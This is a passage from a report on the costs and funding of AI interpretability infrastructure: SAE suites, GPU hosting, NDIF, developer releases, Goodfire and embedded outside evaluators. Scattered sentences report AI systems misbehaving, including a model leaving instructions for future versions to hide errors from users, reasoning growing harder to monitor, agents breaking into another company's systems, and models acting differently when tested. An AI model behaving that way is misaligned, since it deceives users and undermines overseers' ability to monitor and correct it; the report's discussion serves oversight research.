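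The other way to save is to build multi-layer tools from finished single-layer ones. Simply joining them produces many duplicate features, since neighbouring layers often represent the same concept. Google DeepMind instead went through the layers in order and, for each feature it chose, ruled out the most similar features in later layers. It then trained the combined tool, starting with many active features and gradually reducing the number over 50,000 steps. This took less time than starting from random weights because single-layer tools train more efficiently, but again the paper gives no figure for the time saved.

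### Keeping a large model loaded

For hosting, the main cost is GPU memory. A model takes up the same memory whether one person or nobody is using it, so the yearly rent is

hosting cost = number of GPUs × 8,760 × price per GPU-hour

Storing the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B at two bytes each takes 810 gigabytes of memory, and a model with 1 trillion parameters takes 2,000. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes and the newer H200 has 141, according to gpu-cost.pages.dev's *Nebius GPU rental pricing* (2026). A host needs more chips than the parameters alone require, because the experiments also use memory and cloud companies mostly rent these chips in servers of eight.

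| Model | GPU | Minimum to hold the parameters | In full servers | Price per GPU-hour | Yearly rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405 billion | H100 | 11 | 16 | $2.74–$4.50 | $380,000–$630,000 |
| 405 billion | H200 | 6 | 8 | $5.40–$6.88 | $380,000–$480,000 |
| 1 trillion | H100 | 25 | 32 | $2.74–$4.50 | $770,000–$1.26 million |
| 1 trillion | H200 | 15 | 16 | $5.40–$6.88 | $760,000–$960,000 |

The lower H200 price is from Nebius and the higher one is from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Storing parameters at one byte each would halve the memory but also change the activations slightly, which a researcher may not want.

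GPU rents have been rising, which is a problem for a service on a fixed grant. H100 rents have risen 35% since January 2026 and H200 rents 160%, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that Nebius raised its H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 on October 1. Long contracts can protect an operator from such increases. S&P Global Energy, which began publishing daily GPU prices in late 2026, names contract structure as one reason rents are hard to compare.

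### How sharing lowers the cost per user

Most university clusters give each researcher exclusive use of some machines, so ten groups studying the 405B model at the same time need ten copies of it, which take 160 H100s. NNsight and NDIF let them share one copy.

NNsight turns each experiment into a graph of operations. Some connections in the graph copy activations out of the model's computation, and others write changed values back in. The graph doesn't change the model itself, so all users can share one copy. When a model is spread over many GPUs, each GPU receives the whole graph and applies it to the part of the model it holds.

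Sharing also saves time. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with a private machine on models of up to 66 billion parameters. Loading time on the private machine grew almost in proportion to model size, while NDIF users avoided most of that wait because the model was already loaded. Sending experiments over the internet added a roughly constant delay, but NDIF was still faster overall for models of 3 billion parameters or more.

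While the GPUs have spare capacity, the cost per user is the yearly rent divided by the number of users. Rent for the 405B model is $380,000 to $630,000 a year, which would come to $3,800 to $6,300 per group if 100 research groups shared it.

A permanent host is poor value if few people use it. A group that needs the 405B model for ten hours a week could rent sixteen H100s for just those hours and pay $23,000 to $37,000 a year. The permanent host becomes cheaper once about seventeen such groups share it. The break-even number is probably lower, because groups that rent privately also pay for loading time and for the engineering needed to run a model across two servers.

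A small European pilot shows how capacity goes to waste. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the pilot ran NDIF's software for 16 researchers on eight GPUs with 48 gigabytes of memory each. A 70-billion-parameter model took five of the GPUs, an 8-billion-parameter model took two, and GPT-2 small took the last. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters and needs about one per cent of that GPU's memory, but the software did not allow another model to use the rest. Use was also uneven, with few requests in the first weeks and more than 700 on one day near the end. Renting eight comparable GPUs from Nebius would cost about $110,000 to $130,000 a year, or $7,000 to $8,000 per researcher.

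### Engineers, labels and upkeep

Staff can cost more than chips. Google DeepMind credits eight people and two advisers with the first Gemma Scope, and the technical paper on the second has six authors, but neither source gives the time they spent on it. If a suite takes two to four person-years, staff would cost between $300,000 (two person-years at $150,000 each for a university engineer) and $1.3 million (four at the $330,000 that Cottier and colleagues used for OpenAI staff).

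Hosts have to pay engineers every year. Heithoff and colleagues had crashes when they spread a model over several GPUs. When they moved the system to a university supercomputer, they had to rebuild parts of it because the original packaging needed administrator rights. Two to five engineers would cost $300,000 to $1.7 million a year, so even the smallest team would cost nearly as much as the cheapest GPUs for the 405B model.

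Software libraries have almost no costs apart from staff. NNsight wraps all 217 basic operations of PyTorch, the software most researchers use to build neural networks, so its maintainers must keep up with changes to PyTorch as well as new models. Releasing a new suite of interpretability tools also takes work from people outside the company that trained it. Google DeepMind thanks three people who helped put Gemma Scope 2 on Neuronpedia, where they built feature pages, tools for tracing computations and teaching materials.

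Labelling features is cheap per feature, but there are many features:

labelling cost = features × tokens per feature × price per token

Suppose a language model reads 2,000 tokens of example text to describe a feature and another 2,000 to test the description, at $0.10 to $1 per million tokens. Labelling the first Gemma Scope's 30 million features would then cost $12,000 to $120,000. The single-layer SAEs and transcoders in Gemma Scope 2 have about 520 million features, and labelling them all would cost $0.2 million to $2.1 million, possibly more than training the SAEs and transcoders. A sensible operator would label only the tools that people use. The cost also depends on which model does the labelling. The early work that Feldhus and Kopf survey used GPT-4, whereas many later studies used smaller models such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash.

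Storing the finished results costs very little. Neuronpedia's five terabytes would cost $25 to $100 a month to store at the assumed prices. Neuronpedia's main expenses are engineers and the GPUs for live experiments.

### How quickly a suite loses value

A suite loses value when researchers move on to a new family of models, so its yearly cost is

yearly cost = cost of building the suite ÷ years of useful life

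Google released its second suite 17 months after the first, Gemma Scope. If a suite stays useful for that long, a build cost of $0.5 million to $3.1 million for Gemma Scope works out to about $0.4 million to $2.2 million a year. Part of a model's useful life may also pass before its suite is ready. Gemma 3 came out in March 2025 and its suite in December, so researchers had the model for nine months without the tools.

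Seventeen months may be too short. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that most interpretability papers studied models well behind the best available. For some questions, an old model with good tools and many published results can be more useful than a new one without them. Seventeen months may also be too long if researchers lose interest in SAEs.

GPUs hold their value better because they can run whatever model comes next. Andreessen Horowitz found that rents for every GPU it tracked were 9% to 143% higher than if the chips lost value evenly over six years. A host that replaces Llama 3.1 405B with a newer model keeps its machines, its software and most of its staff's knowledge.

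### Scaling a suite to a frontier model

Two simple ways to estimate what a suite would cost for a much larger model give answers that differ by more than a factor of ten.

One way to estimate a suite's cost is to assume that it always takes the same share of the model's training compute. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and 15% of that would cost $9 million to $29 million at current rental prices. For Grok 4, 15% of the estimated $490 million training cost is $74 million.

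The other is to train the same number of tools on the same number of tokens. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and activations 16,384 numbers long. Training five SAEs at each of three sites per layer, each with 131,072 features and each on 8 billion tokens, would take 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about 1% of the model's training compute and would cost $0.6 million to $2 million.

Google's suites suggest that the compute needed for interpretability tools varies as a share of the model's training compute. The first suite took about 14% of the training compute of the two models it covered in full. By the estimates above, the single-layer tools in the second took 1.5% to 5% of the compute used to train the five Gemma 3 models. Developers now train models on far more text, which increases the compute needed to train a model but not the compute needed to train an SAE.

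However, a fixed number of features may be too few for a larger model. If the number grows in proportion to the width of the activations, the suite for Llama 3.1 405B would cost $2.7 million to $9 million in compute. That seems a more realistic upper estimate than 15%, but Neuronpedia lists no tools for this model, so there is no real suite to check it against. Full cross-layer transcoders would cost even more.

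Storage also grows. The same 8 billion tokens would produce about 200 petabytes of activations, which would cost $1 million to $4 million a month to keep. Regenerating them is no longer the obvious alternative, because one run of the model now costs $10,000 to $33,000, while storing the activations from one site costs $2,600 to $10,500 a month. At this size, the advice from Lieberum and colleagues to store activations starts to make sense even at cloud prices.

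### Low and high estimates for each layer

All dollar figures below are calculated. The second column gives the sourced quantities behind them, and the last gives what had to be assumed.

| Item | Sourced quantity | Low (calculated) | High (calculated) | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained tools, per suite** | | | | |
| Gemma Scope, compute | 15% of Gemma 2 9B's compute | $0.1 million | $0.32 million | 25–50% utilisation |
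| Gemma Scope, storage | 20 pebibytes | $0.11 million | $1.4 million | $5–$20 per terabyte-month, 1–3 months |
| Gemma Scope, labels | 30 million features | $0.01 million | $0.12 million | 4,000 tokens per feature, $0.10–$1 per million |
| Gemma Scope 2, compute | Over 1 trillion parameters | $0.07 million | $0.85 million | 8 billion tokens per tool, up to 3.5 trillion parameters |
| Gemma Scope 2, storage | 110 petabytes | $0.2 million | $6.6 million | 40–110 petabytes held for 1–3 months |
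| Gemma Scope 2, labels | List of tools trained | $0.2 million | $2.1 million | All single-layer features labelled |
| Staff for either suite | None | $0.3 million | $1.3 million | 2–4 person-years |
| Suite for a 405B model, compute | None | $0.6 million | $9 million | Features fixed, or growing with model width |
| Suite for a 405B model, storage | None | $1 million | $12 million | 200 petabytes held for 1–3 months |
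| **Hosted models, per year** | | | | |
| GPUs for 405 billion parameters | GPU rents and memory | $0.38 million | $0.63 million | One copy, full servers |
| GPUs for 1 trillion parameters | GPU rents and memory | $0.76 million | $1.26 million | One copy, full servers |
| Staff for a host | None | $0.3 million | $1.7 million | 2–5 engineers |
| **Software libraries, per year** | None | $0.15 million | $1 million | 1–3 engineers |
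| **Databases and interfaces, per year** | GPU rents | $0.25 million | $1.3 million | 1–3 engineers, 4–8 H100s |

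## Why AI developers fund interpretability and what they share

AI developers decide separately whether to study the internals of their own models and whether to release tools that outsiders can use. The research is cheap for a large developer. Even the high estimate for rebuilding the first Gemma Scope, about $3 million, is roughly 0.03% of OpenAI's projected spending on research compute for 2025. Releasing a finished tool costs little more, but it may show competitors how a model works, and most of the benefit goes to other people.

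### When a developer will pay for a tool that everyone can use

A released tool is a public good, and companies tend to spend too little on public goods. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues give the standard reason in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*: a company bears the whole cost of a safety measure but can't capture all of its benefits. Each company can also free-ride, using what others paid for and expecting them to keep paying.

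Let *C* be the cost of a tool and *bᵢ* its value to developer *i*. That developer will pay for the tool alone only if

*bᵢ* > *C*

But the tool is worth building if

*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *bₙ* > *C*

where the sum covers everyone who benefits, including universities and the public.

Suppose five developers would each gain $10 million from a tool that costs $30 million. Together they would gain $50 million, so building it would leave them $20 million better off even if nobody else benefited. No developer will build it alone, though, because that would mean paying $30 million to get $10 million.

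The five developers could split the tool's $30 million cost and pay $6 million each, for a net gain of $4 million each. But the project would survive if one of them dropped out. The other four would pay $7.5 million each and still gain $2.5 million, while the fifth would get the full $10 million benefit without paying. If a second developer also dropped out, the remaining three would pay $10 million each and gain nothing. Every developer therefore has a reason to hold out, and if two or more do, the tool doesn't get built.

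If one developer would instead gain $35 million and the other four still $10 million each, the first developer builds the tool alone for a net gain of $5 million, and the others get $40 million of benefits free. The economist Mancur Olson called such a group "privileged", because at least one member gains enough to provide the good whatever the others do. Blomquist and colleagues apply the idea to powerful states, but it fits companies just as well.

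Even a privileged group may get too little shared infrastructure. Suppose extending the tool to more models would cost another $12 million and be worth $5 million to each of the five developers. The extension would be worth $25 million in total, but the large developer wouldn't pay $12 million for a $5 million gain, so it would build only the tool that suits its own work.

The example's $30 million is more than the high estimate for a real suite of interpretability tools for a 405-billion-parameter model, which is about $22 million for compute, storage and staff. If a suite cost as little as Gemma Scope, any of the five developers would gain by building it alone, although each would still prefer to wait for someone else to build it. So the cost of building tools probably isn't what stops large developers from providing them.

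The decision to release is different because the construction cost has already gone. Let *g* be what the developer gains from sharing the tool and *s* what sharing costs it. It will release the tool only if

*g* > *s*

Suppose the developer with the $35 million gain would get $2 million from sharing the tool, through reputation and outside help, but lose $6 million because competitors would catch up a little. Sharing would leave it $4 million worse off, so it builds the tool and keeps it private, and the others miss out on $40 million of benefits. A funder could change that decision by offering slightly more than $4 million, far less than the $30 million needed to build a second copy of the tool.

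This only works if outsiders can use the tool once they have it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) fits only one model, so an SAE for a closed model is of little use to anyone without access to that model, and of little direct use to competitors. Developers can free-ride on each other's methods and software much more easily than on each other's SAEs.

### What developers have released

Anthropic's main public contribution is a method for tracing how a model arrives at an answer. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes a library that produces attribution graphs, diagrams of the features that led a model to a particular output. A researcher can change the value of a feature and see whether the output changes as the graph suggests. Neuronpedia hosts an interactive version.

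The library works on open-weight models, and Anthropic gives Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B as examples. Outsiders can't use it to trace anything in Claude. The Gemma graphs depend on transcoders from Gemma Scope, so Anthropic's release relied on a tool that Google had paid for.

Others have since extended the library. Neuronpedia reports that a later version supports cross-layer transcoders, and that researchers released sets of these for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma. Teaching videos released with them feature researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire. The library now also supports transcoders that Meta researchers trained for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

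For its best-known interpretability release, in 2024, OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. It published its training code, SAEs for the much older GPT-2 small, and a website for viewing features. Outsiders could see examples of what GPT-4's features responded to, but they couldn't run the SAE on GPT-4 themselves.

| Developer | Release | Models that outsiders can study with it | Does it cover the developer's best model? |
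|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Circuit-tracing library, 2025 | Small Gemma and Llama models | No, nor any other Claude model |
| Google DeepMind | Gemma Scope 2, 2025 | Gemma 3, up to 27 billion parameters | No, Gemini is closed |
| OpenAI | SAEs and training code, 2024 | GPT-2 small | No, only a feature viewer for GPT-4 |
| Meta | Transcoders, supported by 2026 | An 8-billion-parameter Llama model | No |

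None of these releases lets outsiders examine its developer's best model. They do show some exchange between developers: Google supplied transcoders, Anthropic supplied a method and software, and Meta supplied models and later transcoders. It's hard to tell how much companies also free-ride, because a company can use a downloaded library internally without telling anyone.

### What a developer gains by sharing

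Google gets the most from outside labour. Anthropic's Fellows, Neuronpedia's staff and many academics have done work on Gemma that Google didn't have to pay for. Anthropic benefits less directly. It invited outsiders to find new circuits and extend the tools, and it may be able to use their improvements on Claude, but they can't find problems in Claude for it.

A developer can also attract outside labour by releasing only a model. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, examined Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In *I Can See Everything*, Mowshowitz quotes Cammarata's preliminary estimate that roughly 90% of the model's neuron "poles" have one main job. The prospect of such outside work is a good reason to release weights but a weaker one to release tools.

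**Hiring.** Two participants in the Anthropic Fellows programme wrote the circuit-tracing library, with two mentors. Such projects give participants published work and let Anthropic assess possible recruits over a long period. A private project would also let Anthropic assess them, but a public one is probably more attractive to people who want a research career. Recruitment therefore lowers the net cost of funding interpretability, though this doesn't show that Anthropic funds it in order to recruit.

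**Reputation.** Goodfire published Cammarata's findings openly in October 2026, and an anonymous OpenAI employee wrote that the work might be remembered as "a major moment in scientific history", according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. A month later, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of four outside assessors. But OpenAI's interest can't be due entirely to the publication, because its leaders had been talking to Goodfire since the summer.

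Regulators and customers may trust a company more if it lets others check its work. When OpenAI announced its assessors, it said the programme supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California had just sued OpenAI over incidents in which its AI agents got out of control. Such pressure has persuaded developers to admit a few evaluators, but it hasn't led them to publish tools for their closed models, probably because officials have asked for independent assessments, not tools.

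### What sharing costs

Staff time is the smallest cost. Anthropic's library needed two Fellows and two mentors, and Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, did the work on the interface. A year of four people's time would cost at most about $1.3 million. Hosting outside evaluators is harder, since the developer has to approve conversations, answer requests and review drafts for secrets.

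A bigger problem is that publishing SAEs exposes details of the model. An SAE takes in a list of activations, so the shape of its file reveals the list's length. A suite that covers every layer also reveals how many layers the model has. Developers of closed models treat such details as secrets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, now has staff working inside Anthropic with access close to an employee's, but CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that model architecture is off limits to them. If Anthropic published a full set of SAEs for Claude, it would make public architectural details that it withholds from METR.

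Developers also worry about helping their competitors. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". The assessment wasn't about interpretability, but the same concern would apply to any interpretability finding that helps a company train better models. Blomquist and colleagues call this the entanglement of safety and capability, in which some safety measures also advance what AI can do, so sharing them spreads the capability too.

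Finally, sharing raises security concerns. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some information relevant to its safety work could be useful to malicious actors. Someone with access to a model's internals might also be able to reconstruct its parameters by recording enough of its computations. Bau's proposal for a trusted host addresses this risk by limiting outgoing data. OpenAI has instead chosen physical control, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists a secure, on-site environment among its protocols.

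Apart from staff time, a developer gives up much less by sharing a tool for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because anyone can already download the open model's parameters, count its layers and record its activations. This difference explains the pattern of releases better than the cost of building tools does. Google could afford to train SAEs for Gemini, and may have done so, but it would give up more by publishing them than it did by publishing SAEs for Gemma.

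### Does interpretability already pay for itself?

If interpretability makes models better or cheaper, companies will fund it without help from governments or foundations. In *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, plex (2024) argued that this was already happening. The United States spent 4.4% of its federal budget on the space race at its peak, and plex suggests it was willing to do so partly because landing a rocket on the moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. AI companies might similarly support interpretability because seeing inside a model helps them find inefficiencies and build more capable models.

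The post's only evidence is a statement by the developers of Hyena, an alternative to the attention mechanism in most language models that needs less computing on long texts, that tests from interpretability research had informed its design. This shows that interpretability can help with capabilities, but it is weak evidence of why companies pay for it. In a later note, *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* reports other commercial explanations from commenters, who suggested that interpretability trains people for ordinary machine-learning jobs and that AI companies find it easy to judge because it draws on skills they already have.

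There are good reasons to doubt that the commercial motive is so strong. Interpretability may improve researchers' general understanding of models, which could help with many later decisions, but an interpretability team can't show how much of the resulting profit came from its work. Companies tend to neglect work like this because managers find it easier to reward results they can trace. It also isn't clear that interpretability has provided the most important insights behind better models. Still, the lack of an immediate product doesn't prove that the motive is altruistic. A company with patient leaders may pay for research that it expects to need in several years, or for research that attracts staff and reassures officials.

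Results since the post support both sides. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* says that maps of a model's features generally did no better than simpler methods when researchers tried to use them for practical jobs such as lie detection. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* takes the opposite view of the field as a whole, and argues that the best interpretability techniques tend to be ones that can directly improve models. The company Goodfire says that it halved a language model's hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) by using interpretability during training. This is the company's claim about its own product, but it's the kind of result that a customer would pay for.

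AI developers could easily have hired more interpretability researchers in 2025, which also suggests that they didn't see interpretability as an important route to better models. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025) guesses that there were fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers in the world. At $330,000 each, Cottier and colleagues' figure for pay at OpenAI, they would cost about $50 million a year, or around 0.6% of OpenAI's projected spending on research compute for 2025. Investors have since put much more money into the field, so the commercial case is probably stronger now than when plex made it.

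But commercial success won't necessarily produce shared infrastructure. If interpretability improves a developer's product, the developer has more reason both to do the research and to keep the results to itself (in the model above, both *b* and *s* go up). Even if companies will fund interpretability research anyway, as a sceptic might say, they may not provide the tools that outsiders need.

Some developers also give a reason that has little to do with near-term profit. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described "a race between interpretability and model intelligence", a phrase that Goodfire quotes with approval. He worries that companies will deploy extremely capable models before anyone can tell what those models are doing internally. On this view, even good tools may be nearly worthless if they arrive a few years late.

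How urgently developers need interpretability depends partly on how well the alternatives work. The cheapest alternative is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning became harder to monitor. OpenAI also found that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, began leaving instructions during training advising its future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI caught this, so monitoring still works at least some of the time. But developers stand to gain more from tools that examine a model's internals as they become less able to learn from what it writes.

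### Goodfire and what a start-up can sell

Investors in start-ups are a newer source of money for interpretability. Goodfire has raised $207 million from them in three rounds.

| Round | Amount | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|
| Seed, August 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners |
| Series A, April 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures |
| Series B, February 2026 | $150 million | B Capital |

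Anthropic invested in Goodfire's second funding round. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a model's computations, is one of the best bets for making models understandable and steerable (Verdict, *Goodfire secures $50m funding to advance AI interpretability research*). Investors in the third round valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion.

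By the high estimates above, a host for a 1-trillion-parameter model would cost about $3 million a year including staff, so the $207 million that investors put into Goodfire could fund one for about 70 years. But those investors expect a return, so Goodfire has to sell something that people can't get free.

In 2025, Goodfire was developing Ember, a platform that gave users direct, programmable access to a model's internals. *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* said that the company would develop it in partnership with customers. *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, which announced Goodfire's third funding round, describes a "model design environment" that the company uses for its own research and with its customers. The environment can be used to find out what a model has learned, change the model's behaviour during training, and monitor it once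 it is in use.

Goodfire now works with a small number of partners, including Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation. Some want better or safer models, while others want to find out what a scientific model has learned. For example, Goodfire examined a model built by Prima Mente, which studies brain biology, and says it identified a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease. Hospitals and drug companies might pay well for results like this. Most of the work behind each result goes into a single customer's model.

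Goodfire can sell expert staff, a private platform and findings about a customer's own model. It has good reason to keep the platform private, because customers who could download it would have less need to hire the company. It also has to keep its customers' models confidential. It loses less by giving away general findings, which bring in recruits and customers, and tools for open-weight models, such as its SAE for Llama 3.3 70B.

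Cammarata's essay reports the most prominent general finding so far. In 2023, while at OpenAI, he managed to interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now estimates that about 70% of the neurons in a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The two figures come from different methods, and Mowshowitz warns that such comparisons are not like for like. Hindustan Times reports that Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, worries that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. If Cammarata is right, researchers may be able to study neurons directly in some cases where they now train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which would make trained tools less important.

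The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, when staff were trying to understand why OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). A price above $5 billion would have been at least four times Goodfire's February valuation. The acquisition would also have given OpenAI control of one of the few independent suppliers of interpretability, and OpenAI could then have decided who else got to use Goodfire's platform.

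Start-ups add people and money to interpretability, but they mostly provide private services and club goods. A university group that can't pay may still benefit from what Goodfire publishes, but it can't count on a product staying available. Goodfire withdrew its Llama 3 interface, for example.

### Closed models and outside evaluators

A university group can get more access to an open-weight model by spending more, but for a closed model it also needs the developer's permission, and no developer sells the public the kind of access that interpretability research needs. Hosting a closed model with 1 trillion parameters might need no more GPUs than hosting an open model of the same size, but the host wouldn't have the closed model's weights.

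Developers began to give a few more outsiders access in the autumn of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. In September, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work within the company with access similar to an employee's, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues for such access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It points out that outsiders have often examined only the final version of a model, shortly before release, which is too late to catch problems that arise during training or while the company is using the model internally. Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently. Access to internals in particular could help with this,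 since a model's activations might show that it has recognised a test even if its answer doesn't.

The evaluators' terms vary a lot, and most of them say more about documents and outputs than about internals.

| Evaluator | Developer | What the announced terms cover |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors see them, but not model architecture |
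| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Code, data, training records, and queries to versions of a model saved during training |
| METR | OpenAI | Outputs from saved versions in one large training run, with monitoring records |
| Transluce | OpenAI | OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training |

Six METR employees have office space at Anthropic and use company hardware. Anthropic can't veto their findings, although it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. The terms are generous for a risk assessment, but the ban on access to details of the model's architecture could hinder interpretability, because researchers need to know where in the model to read activations. Anthropic could avoid this problem by providing software that returns activations without revealing the full design.

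Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control. The team can query a saved version of a model to see how its behaviour changed during training, but a query normally returns an answer, not the activations behind it. UA.News reports that OpenAI may withhold material to protect intellectual property or security, or because sharing it isn't technically feasible, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation, which is different from interpretability.

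Only Goodfire's terms explicitly include the analysis of model internals. Goodfire will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI and use its platform there. OpenAI says the main audience is its own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems right. The arrangement shows that OpenAI is willing to let outsiders examine a closed model's internals under its supervision, even when they work for a company Anthropic has invested in, but the arrangement doesn't let anyone else repeat Goodfire's experiments.

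Critics say the programme falls short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says the assessors have very narrow access. She says only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Both points are fair, but a pilot of a few weeks or months is still far from employee-like access.

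Anthropic funds the work of Accenture, the consultancy it named as its first embedded evaluator, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has written an open letter objecting to assessors having other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic has also discussed pilots in which nonprofits would use their own funding. This protects the nonprofits' independence, but it means donors have to cover the cost of the evaluations, even though Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter.

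None of these arrangements amounts to shared infrastructure, because the developer chooses a handful of organisations, agrees a list of questions with them and can end the work when the pilot is over. A shared service would have to let many groups ask questions without the developer approving each one, as NDIF does for open-weight models. Funders could help by paying for the software, the host, and research into how easily someone could steal a model through such a service. They would still need one developer to be the first to take part. Until then, the university group can look for a truth direction in Llama 3.1 405B, but it can find out whether GPT-6 Astra has one only if Goodfire looks for it and OpenAI allows the result to be shared.

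## Government funding

The US government funds the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), the service the university group can use to look for a truth direction in Llama 3.1 405B. Other public programmes that support interpretability mostly give researchers project grants or supercomputer time. That support can produce a new tool or finding, but it doesn't keep a large model loaded year after year.

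### The National Deep Inference Fabric

In 2024, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern University in Boston to build NDIF. HigherGov's copy of the federal award record, *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, lists the award as running from 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2028. NSF commits the money in stages, starting with $1.6 million and reaching a total of $6.2 million by August 2025. The remaining $2.8 million still depended on later decisions.

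The grant pays for the hosted models, the software library that researchers use to write experiments, and a national training programme. For the training, Northeastern planned online modules, course materials and workshops with a network of 63 universities and colleges. The training matters because a permanent host is good value only if enough groups use it. NSF also hopes that NDIF will be useful in fields such as medicine and linguistics, where few people have worked with a model's activations.

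The $9 million grant, spread evenly over four years, is $2.25 million a year. By the estimates above, the engineers for a host and a library cost $0.45 million to $2.7 million a year. The grant can therefore pay for a reasonable team, but it would be stretched if it had to cover GPUs on top of training and university overheads.

NDIF uses GPUs in DeltaAI, a cluster at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois. NCSA predicted in *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI* that the cluster would triple the centre's computing capacity for AI. DeltaAI is part of NSF's own group of research computers, and the NDIF award record shows no plans to pass money to other institutions. Northeastern therefore probably doesn't pay for the computing out of its $9 million.

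This in-kind contribution should be counted as part of what the government spends on NDIF. Renting enough H100s to keep one copy of Llama 3.1 405B loaded for four years would cost $1.5 million to $2.5 million at late-2026 prices. But computing time is less flexible than cash, because NDIF can't use it to pay an engineer.

If nobody renews NDIF's grant, researchers will still have the NNsight code, although it will go out of date unless someone maintains it. The hosted models will go offline once nobody pays the engineers, or once the cluster's operator gives the GPUs to other projects. Keeping one copy of the 405B model online would cost about $0.7 million to $2.3 million a year with rented GPUs and two to five engineers. A student who started a five-year doctorate in autumn 2026 can count on the service for less than two years.

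NDIF's director has asked the government for longer-term support. *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (Bau, McGrath and colleagues, 2025) recommended sustained funding for NDIF and similar projects. It also recommended that NSF and the departments of energy and defence set aside computing for interpretability. The paper, written in March 2025 while the Trump administration was preparing its AI policy, argued that the United States was falling behind. OpenAI gave outsiders no view inside its reasoning models, so researchers were studying DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, instead.

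Bau runs NDIF and McGrath co-founded Goodfire, so both stood to gain from more spending on interpretability. The DeepSeek example also supports opening up American models more than it supports funding NDIF, because NDIF can host a Chinese open-weight model as easily as an American one. The case for sustained funding is strong without that example, because NDIF's costs will continue after the grant ends.

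### The National AI Research Resource

NDIF also draws on the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a US programme that gives researchers access to computers, data, software and AI models. NSF leads it with 13 other federal agencies and 28 private contributors, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. The programme launched as a pilot in January 2024 and had supported more than 800 projects by September 2026 (MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*).

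A team gets an allocation, a fixed amount of time on one of the participating computers, rather than cash. An interpretability group can use its allocation to run open-weight models and train tools for them. Training SAEs is a good fit because it is a large job with a definite end. Training all of the first Gemma Scope would take roughly 36,000 to 72,000 H100-hours, but a group could train a small part of such a suite with a modest allocation. It would still need money for salaries from another source.

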